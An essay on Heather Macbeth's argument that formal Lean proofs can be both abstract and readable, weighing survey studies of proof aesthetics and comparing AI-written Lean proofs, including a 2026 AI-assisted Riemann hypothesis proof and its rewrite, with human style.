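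A vector bundle attaches a vector space to each point of a manifold. For instance, each place on Earth has a plane of all possible wind velocities there. The pairs of a place and a wind velocity form a four-dimensional space, called the total space of the bundle. The theorem is that the total space of a smooth vector bundle is a smooth manifold.

A direct proof constructs the charts. Over a small enough region, two coordinates give the place and two more give the velocity. Where two such regions overlap, the rule for converting coordinates is

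(x, v) ↦ (h(x), g(x)v),

where h converts positions and g(x) is the matrix that converts velocities at x. The author checks that this is smooth because h and g are.

The abstract proof uses "modelled on" in a broader sense. A space X is modelled on a space Y, which doesn't have to be flat, if overlapping pieces cover X and each piece matches a piece of Y. The total space is modelled on the product of the Earth's surface and a plane, because over a small region one can write the velocity as two numbers and leave the place as a point on the Earth. That product is in turn modelled on flat four-dimensional space, because the Earth's surface is modelled on a plane.

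Composing these two modellings gives charts for the total space. By a general lemma, the conversion rules between these charts are smooth if the rules for the first modelling are smooth. Those rules are (p, v) ↦ (p, g(p)v), where p is a place on the Earth, and they are smooth by the definition of a smooth vector bundle. The proof no longer uses the map h. The lemma also implies, for example, that a covering space, such as an endless spiral staircase above a circle, is a smooth manifold if the space below it is.

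Macbeth admits that this proof is more obscure than would be acceptable in prose. Her standard is therefore looser than the one in *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026), which counts a formal proof as readable only if people find it no harder to understand than the informal version. The antilipschitz proof might pass that test, but the vector-bundle proof fails it. A reader who knows only the ordinary meaning of "chart" would surely prefer the direct calculation.

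### How general is general enough?

Macbeth describes herself as a Platonist about where arguments belong, in that she thinks an argument has a natural context and a good author finds it. Patrick Massot, a mathematician at Paris-Saclay University, makes the related point in Quanta Magazine's *In Math, Rigor Is Vital* (2026) that with abstraction "you are forced to understand what really makes things work".

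The case for reuse doesn't depend on this Platonism. Even if mathematicians invent their concepts, one lemma can serve both contractions and the operator A, so two authors don't each have to prove it. Commelin and Topaz give another practical reason. Partway through their project, they had to extend the definition of Ext to a wider class of objects. Proofs that relied only on Ext's stated properties should still work after such a change, and Lean flags any that don't.

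But these practical reasons don't determine a single natural context. The argument about closed range, for instance, needs only that inputs are close whenever their outputs are close enough, without a fixed factor relating the two distances. The map x³ on the real numbers satisfies this condition, since |x − y|³ ≤ 4|x³ − y³|, but it isn't antilipschitz because it shrinks distances near zero by arbitrarily large factors. The natural context could therefore be antilipschitz maps or the larger class that includes x³. I'd choose antilipschitz maps, because the two conditions are equivalent for linear operators and "antilipschitz" is easier to explain. That choice is based on what suits readers, though, and a Platonist would presumably want a different kind of reason.

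Some arguments may have no general form worth stating. Commelin and Topaz give the example of connectivity reduction in combinatorics, where one proves a result about graphs or similar objects by reducing it to the connected ones. The objects, and what "connected" means, vary so much that no single theorem reasonably covers them all, and only the strategy can be reused. Macbeth's two examples come from analysis and geometry, and her advice may suit those subjects better than it suits combinatorics.

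Contributors to a shared library also have to choose one version. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, told Quanta Magazine that the Lean community makes these choices fairly democratically, but that "in many cases, there's not one correct decision". If she is right, an argument's context in Mathlib depends partly on what the contributors agreed on.

### Reading without a break

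At the end of the essay, Macbeth uses one argument to defend both algorithms and abstraction:

- In prose, an unfamiliar concept or a computer program breaks the reading. Readers have to find a book that explains the concept, or go and run the program.
- In a proof assistant, readers can follow a link to the concept or run the algorithm on the spot, and the software has checked that each does its job in the proof.
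- The beauty of a proof depends on the experience of reading it.
- So formal proofs can include more abstraction and more computation without becoming less beautiful.

Nobody seems to have published a reply to the essay, but work on related questions bears on each step.

The contrast between prose and formal proofs is partly one between paper and screens, since prose proofs can have links too. *Explorable Proofs* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to translate written proofs into Lean, then uses the result to add interactive explanations to the original text. If such systems work well, Macbeth's argument for more abstraction would also apply to prose. The formal version would still differ in guaranteeing that the linked lemma applies.

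A link saves the reader a trip to the library, but not the effort of learning the concept. Learning "antilipschitz" might take a minute, but the definition of the general sense of "modelled on" leads to other definitions, and a reader who follows them all has stopped reading the proof, just like someone who went to find a book. The main theorem of the liquid tensor experiment depends on several thousand definitions.

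Proof assistants do save another kind of effort, that of keeping a whole proof in mind. Scholze said that while looking for his proof he couldn't keep all the objects in his "RAM", and that Lean helped people find their way through it. According to Commelin and Topaz, contributors could work on one part without remembering, or even understanding, the whole project. Avigad (2023), in *The design of mathematical language*, similarly says that mathematics has ways to bring out information when people need it and suppress it when it would distract them. A good general lemma does this, because readers can accept it and carry on, and read its proof only if they want to.

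Formal proofs can also interrupt the reader. *Chebyshev quotients, Demazure multiplicities, and Dyck-path models* (2026) describes how hard it was to turn Lean files into a readable paper. The files spelled out rewriting steps, conversions between types of number and other bookkeeping that a mathematician would skip, so the human authors had to work out the underlying ideas and reconstruct the narrative. An AI system wrote the files, so they are weak evidence about what a careful human author can do.

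Few mathematicians can benefit yet. *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026) roughly estimates that at most 1% of people who practise mathematics use a proof assistant in their work. For everyone else, Lean itself is unfamiliar and interrupts their reading.

### Beauty and the experience of reading

Macbeth takes the connection between beauty and reading from Ulianov Montaño, who compared proofs to stories in *Ugly Mathematics* (2012). He used the comparison to explain why mathematicians find computer-assisted proofs ugly. In his view, the ugliness doesn't essentially come from problems with the evidence, and a proof that isn't beautiful may leave mathematicians indifferent. If he is right, Lean's guarantee of correctness won't make a proof beautiful, and Macbeth needs the links to make it beautiful by keeping the story going.

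Inglis and Aberdein's *Beauty Is Not Simplicity* (2014) provides some evidence about what mathematicians find beautiful. They asked 255 mathematicians, more than half of them PhD students, to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rate how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it. They calculated the correlation between the ratings for each adjective and the ratings for "beautiful". Correlations between −0.21 and 0.21 are too small to distinguish from zero.

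| Adjective | Correlation with "beautiful" |
|---|---|
| elegant | 0.75 |
| enlightening | 0.57 |
| polished | 0.40 |
| lucid | 0.36 |
| abstract | 0.13 |
| general | 0.12 |
| simple | 0.08 |
| tedious | −0.24 |
| confusing | −0.27 |
| awkward | −0.39 |

The result for "simple" is a problem for anyone who thinks that simplicity makes a proof beautiful. It is less of a problem for Macbeth's preference for a short and simple recipe, because the participants rated whole proofs as written, not recipes.

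The results for "lucid", "polished", "confusing" and "awkward" give her modest support, because these words describe what a proof is like to read. The results for "abstract" and "general" are less helpful. Abstract proofs don't get lower ratings for beauty, though one might expect them to if abstraction regularly spoiled the reading of prose proofs. But the mathematicians who wrote those proofs had presumably left out the abstractions that would have annoyed their readers, so we can't tell from the survey what would have happened if they had kept them in.

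Mathematicians also disagree about individual proofs: in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein asked a group of them to assess the same proof and found widespread disagreement about its aesthetics, intricacy, precision and usefulness. Some people who write formal proofs don't look for beauty in how a proof reads. *Pursuit of Truth and Beauty in Lean 4* (2026), a thesis on formalising several areas of mathematics, finds beauty in "the abstraction that unites" and explicitly not in graceful presentation.

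Even if unbroken reading makes a proof more beautiful, readers may not understand it any better. Kinnear and Inglis (2025), in *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, gave 146 undergraduates Georg Cantor's proof that the numbers between 0 and 1 are uncountable, meaning that no list can contain them all. Students who felt they understood the proof gave it somewhat higher aesthetic ratings (a correlation of 0.24). But the ratings were almost unrelated to scores on a comprehension test (0.06) or to the quality of the students' written summaries (−0.02). This suggests that people can find a proof clear and attractive without grasping it, though the study covered only one proof and one second-year course, so the result may not hold for experienced mathematicians reading Lean.

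Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study has a related worry about modern proofs in general. He told Quanta Magazine that older proofs had "a kind of grittiness" that made them less elegant but easy for a person to understand. In the same article, Buzzard says he wants his formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to "slip down the throat". If Venkatesh is right, some of the interruptions Macbeth wants to remove may help readers understand.

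## How AI-written proofs compare with the style she recommends

People wrote the formal proofs in Macbeth's essay and cared how they would read. A year later, AI systems were writing Lean proofs too. In her talk *Proofs and the tools they use*, Macbeth (2025) imagined mathematicians proving lemmas at the push of a button and asked, "What if these proofs are terrible?" She gave the talk on 27 April 2025 at ICERM, a mathematics institute at Brown University.

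Macbeth took Lean proofs of competition problems from recent AI papers and set her own versions beside them. The slides cover seven problems, which she chose herself, so they can't show how common any fault was. She left the systems unnamed because she was quoting them mostly to criticise. But the researchers who published these proofs chose to print them, and people don't usually print their worst examples.

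### Seven competition problems

In one problem from the 1987 AIME, an American competition for strong school students, the whole numbers x and y satisfy y² + 3x²y² = 30x² + 517, and the task is to find 3x²y². Macbeth notes that y² is at most 517, so y lies between −22 and 22, and then tries every case. The bound holds because the equation can be rewritten as (3x² + 1)(y² − 10) = 507, where the first factor is at least 1. Only y = 7 and y = −7 work, with x² = 4, so the answer is 588. As in the recipe for the wallpaper groups, a few facts leave finitely many values to try.

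The fourth problem of the 1990 AIME asks for the positive solution of

1/(x² − 10x − 29) + 1/(x² − 10x − 45) = 2/(x² − 10x − 69).

A contestant would probably write u for x² − 10x − 29, which turns the equation into 1/u + 1/(u − 16) = 2/(u − 40). Multiplying by all three denominators gives

(u − 16)(u − 40) + u(u − 40) = 2u(u − 16).

The left side is 2u² − 96u + 640 and the right side is 2u² − 32u, so −64(u − 10) = 0 and u = 10. Then x² − 10x − 39 = 0, which factorises as (x − 13)(x + 3) = 0, so the positive solution is 13. The AI system had an easier task than the contestant, because the Lean statement already gave the answer.

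Macbeth's version has two steps and doesn't use u. It clears denominators, then uses a Gröbner basis computation to show that (x − 13)(x + 3) is a combination of the known equations. The combination is simple here, since the left side minus the right side is −64(x − 13)(x + 3). Substituting u keeps the algebra short for a person, much as Peres's symmetry steps kept his search short, but a computer can expand the original polynomials without it.

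Her proof of the sixth problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) divides the work differently. If a, b and c are the sides of a triangle, the problem is to prove that

a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0.

Macbeth starts from another expression:

(a + b − c)(c + a − b)(c − a)² + (b + c − a)(a + b − c)(a − b)² + (c + a − b)(b + c − a)(b − c)².

The expression can't be negative, because any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, which makes factors like a + b − c positive, and the remaining factors are squares. Expanding the expression and halving it gives the target. For sides 3, 4 and 5, the expression is 32 + 12 + 24 = 68, and the target is 34. A reader can follow this in seconds but gets no hint of how anyone would think of the expression. The author still has to supply the idea, and the computer does only the expansion.

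The AI-written proofs were much longer than they needed to be. Macbeth said that much of the proof for a 2001 AIME problem was irrelevant, and that the model "does not understand the full strength of the automation" it was using (`linarith` and `simp`). She saw the same fault in the earlier examples. Proofs with this fault may include steps to establish facts that `linarith` would have worked out by itself.

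### Why the systems didn't write this way

Macbeth's first explanation was that developers trained these systems to produce proofs and gave them no extra reward for short or good ones. She thought the systems could perhaps learn to trim the obvious excess with a little effort. But a trimmed proof can still be hard to understand, and she asked whether developers could also reward the patterns that people find easier to follow.

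The pattern she had in mind was the one from her essay: a few steps, each of which calls a standard algorithm with a precise scope. She described this style as "hard to write but easy to read" for humans. She offered three possible reasons why AI systems rarely used it:

- Some of the tactics were fairly new. Both `polyrith` and `positivity` date from 2022.
- `polyrith` replaces itself with the line it suggests, so the word hardly ever appears in the finished files on which developers train their models.
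- People rarely write proofs in this style, so there is little of it in prose for a model to learn from either.

The second reason is ingenious but explains only part of the gap, because the finished files contain the `linear_combination` lines that `polyrith` suggested. A model could learn to write such lines, but it would then have to produce the coefficients itself, which `polyrith` was meant to do.

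This reason is also weaker now that the Sage server behind `polyrith` has shut down. Its successor `grobner` stays in the file, where a model can learn from it. The more general tactic `grind` stays there too, and it should make proofs shorter, since one call can replace many small steps. But `grind` fits Macbeth's description less well. It combines algebra, linear arithmetic, reasoning about equalities and case analysis, and a reader can't tell from the word alone which of these a step needs. An AI system that ended every proof with `grind` would write very short recipes that left readers to guess the method. Nobody seems to have measured how much the tactic has changed AI-written proofs.

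### AI-written proofs in 2026

Macbeth's examples are now out of date, because the systems she criticised were proving school competition problems, whereas in 2026 AI systems prove research theorems and formalise them in Lean. Researchers have also built tools for the trimming she suggested. She cited one, ImProver, which rewrites a Lean proof to improve a chosen measure such as its length. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) lists several later ones. ProofOptimizer simplifies proofs with a specially trained model and cuts their length by more than half on competition problems. LeanPolish supplies tens of thousands of small, verified edits that shorten Lean proofs, and another project turns parts of AI-written proofs into reusable lemmas.

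Most of these tools optimize for proof length, which is easy to measure. Rewarding a readable style, which Macbeth asks about, is harder because someone must first find a way to measure it.

Aryal's own study is the most detailed comparison of AI and human Lean proofs so far. He compiled 96 randomly chosen projects from the library of AI-written mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 36,000 theorems in all. He compared them with Mathlib and with two research formalisations by people. The figures below are medians over projects:

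| | Mathlib | OpenAI | Human research projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per theorem | 18.5 | 27.0 | 29.0 |
| Intermediate claims per 100 steps | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.64 |
| Unused hypotheses | 8% | 12% | 14% |

The last column matters because reviewers polish Mathlib's proofs before accepting them. OpenAI's proofs are longer than Mathlib's but about as long as those in the human research projects. Their extra intermediate claims are the only feature that distinguishes them from both groups.

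These claims often save no work. For example, suppose a ≤ b and b ≤ c, and the goal is a ≤ c + 1. A proof might first state that a ≤ c, name this fact, and use it once. Naming a fact shortens a proof only if the proof uses it several times. Aryal found that 40% of OpenAI's proofs are larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% of Mathlib's. A claim that is used once isn't always bad style, since it can still show a reader where the argument is going. Most of Mathlib's intermediate claims are of that kind.

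Aryal also measured the proof terms that the kernel checks, whereas Macbeth's standard applies to the recipe. He found that OpenAI's proofs are longer than Mathlib's mostly because they call more automation, and each call can write a long derivation into the proof term. This extra length is not a fault by Macbeth's standard, because she wanted authors to hand more work to algorithms, and OpenAI's systems do so more than Mathlib's contributors.

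OpenAI's proofs don't seem to use automation in quite the way Macbeth recommends. The pattern that most distinguishes them is a chain of equations with a call to `omega`, a decision procedure for linear arithmetic with whole numbers, in the middle. This pattern is unusually strong in 6.3% of OpenAI's theorems, compared with 0.7% of Mathlib's and 0.5% of those in the human research projects. In the Chebyshev example, Macbeth replaced the chain with a list of facts and one tactic call, whereas a proof that keeps the chain and uses a tactic to justify its steps automates only those small steps.

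Aryal's work also gives some evidence about abstraction. Aryal calculated how much shorter each proof could be if it proved every repeated piece once and reused it. OpenAI's proofs achieve 31% of the available saving and Mathlib's achieve 73%. Among proofs that call no automation, the figures are 55% and 86%. This is a rough guide to abstraction because it counts only exact repetitions, so it would miss two arguments that look different but are cases of the same general lemma.

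*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares which earlier results AI and human proofs cite, and reports that AI systems tend to build an argument from foundational tools where people cite a later, more established result. In the Lax–Milgram example, that would probably mean repeating an argument with sequences when the library already has a lemma about antilipschitz maps. If the finding holds for Lean proofs generally, AI systems have come closer to following Macbeth's advice about algorithms than her advice about abstraction.

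### Seventeen million lines

In her 2025 talk, Macbeth quoted remarks that the mathematician Alex Kontorovich had made at a workshop in 2023. He said his "holy grail" was for AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but his nightmare was that it would do so in a million lines of code that no human could understand, and that mathematicians would spend the rest of their lives trying to find out what it meant.

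The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, counts 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Mathlib already contained the statement, which experts had vetted, so there was little doubt about what the code proved.

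Some mathematicians said that the proof did not help them understand the theorem. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, quotes Maksym Radziwill of New York University as saying that the object of mathematics is the question "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all". McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

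This looks like Kontorovich's nightmare, but 17 times longer. Its length alone doesn't settle whether it breaches Macbeth's standard. Her point that a long proof can have a short recipe doesn't defend it, because these lines are the recipe, which Lean expands into something even longer. A better defence is that most of the code builds tools for the final argument. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, that argument needs only 6.6% of the proof, and the rest includes many established theories that Mathlib lacked. If that share refers to lines, the final argument takes about 1.1 million, which is close to Kontorovich's number.

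Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, and nobody thinks this makes it badly written, because people read it one lemma at a time. Macbeth's essay is also about single statements. To apply her standard to the Riemann proof, someone would have to read individual lemmas and check whether each has a short recipe, uses tactics with a clear purpose, and is stated for the right kind of object. The online map shows which tactics the files use, but not whether the lemmas meet these criteria.

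Still, there were bad signs. Jay reports that only one of the 175,187 files contained any comments. Alpöge had said that a version in ordinary language came to more than 250,000 pages. But Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called this number a joke. The real figure was about 60,000 pages, and he added, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end".

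### Rewriting the proof

He was soon proved right about the Lean code. Volunteers first tried to shrink it by deleting everything that the final theorems didn't use. According to Jay, this could remove only about 8%, and the smaller version never compiled. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a complete rewrite made with Claude. One edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. An ordinary computer can build it in one or two hours if Mathlib is already in place, whereas a powerful machine took 21 hours to build the original. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this edition proves exactly the same five theorems and passed all his checks.

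I think the rewrite is better evidence about the original's style than the 17 million lines alone. A proof may be long because the theorem is hard, but here the same theorems have a recipe more than 200 times shorter, so their difficulty can't explain most of the length.

Sernau's team also released a second edition for people to read, with clearer structure and more documentation. It has about 300,000 lines, roughly four times as many as the compact one. So even the team that did the shortening didn't think the shortest version was the most readable. Rewarding AI systems for short proofs may therefore not teach them good style.

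Others tried to explain the argument. Bartosz Naskręcki's atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides it into three parts. The first and hardest gives an upper bound for certain sums over prime numbers, on arbitrarily late stretches of the number line. The second shows that a zero to the right of the vertical line would violate this bound. The third uses a known symmetry of the zeta function. Zeros off the line come in pairs, one on each side, so ruling them out on the right also rules them out on the left.

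That outline makes the last two parts fairly easy to follow, but nearly all the difficulty is in the first. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, directed AI systems in writing a 265-page guide. It reduces the main bound to thirteen hypotheses in classical language but doesn't prove any of them outright. McBurnett lists two shorter accounts, including one of 73 pages by Jimmie Adriazola, who wrote it with Claude and states which steps he still takes on trust. By the end of November people could follow the proof's overall structure, but they still relied on Lean for its hardest part.

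A readable proof can still be flawed. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof appeared, written without AI in ordinary mathematical prose. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents formalised it and found that the whole argument depends on a step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Masullo's proof therefore didn't establish the theorem, and mathematicians couldn't explain the proof that had been checked.

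### The right proof

Three months earlier, Terence Tao described the first of these situations in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). He warned that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. He thinks such a proof should count as incomplete, and that solving a problem also includes explaining the solution, getting other mathematicians to absorb it, and finally working it into the standard theory. At that last stage, mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality and give it "its right proof rather than its first proof".

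Macbeth also wants natural generality from abstraction, but Tao treats it as the result of a long process involving a whole community. He calls this stage the slowest and the one that AI tools are least able to optimise. The five-day rewrite is consistent with his view. It gave mathematicians a shorter proof of the same five statements, but they have yet to decide which of its ideas belong in a textbook, or in what form.

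Tao also thinks a proof can be too slickly written. When people write proofs, they often leave signs of which parts they found difficult, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these signs to see where to slow down. AI-written text can remove this "natural friction", so that routine and difficult steps look equally easy. Macbeth values proofs that people can read without interruption, but such proofs might have the same fault.

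Her style could also help with it, though. If `linarith` and `grobner` each handle routine steps in one word, most of the remaining text is the difficult part. This depends on the author using each tactic for the kind of step it suits. A proof that used `grind` everywhere would be slick in the way Tao dislikes.

In October 2026, before the Riemann proof, Avigad and colleagues objected to calls to formalise all of mathematics as quickly as possible. They favour formalising it, and using AI to do so, but they think a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it. Their example is a project to formalise Maryna Viazovska's theorem about packing spheres in eight dimensions. In February 2026, before the project's team had finished, the company Math, Inc. produced AI-written code for her sphere-packing results. The team tried to clean up the code, found this more trouble than it was worth, and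 threw the code away. They went back to writing a good version themselves, still with plenty of help from AI.

Starting the Riemann proof again also improved it far more than deleting lines did, which supports their view that quality is hard to add afterwards. But the example weakens their warning that a poor formalisation of known results is worse than none, at least if the warning is extended to new theorems. Alpöge's code was enormous and almost uncommented, yet it gave Sernau's team a correct argument to rewrite and other people something to build on. Within ten days, according to McBurnett, the company Axiom had extended the method to a version of the hypothesis for families of number systems, though its result still depends on three published theorems that nobody has formalised.
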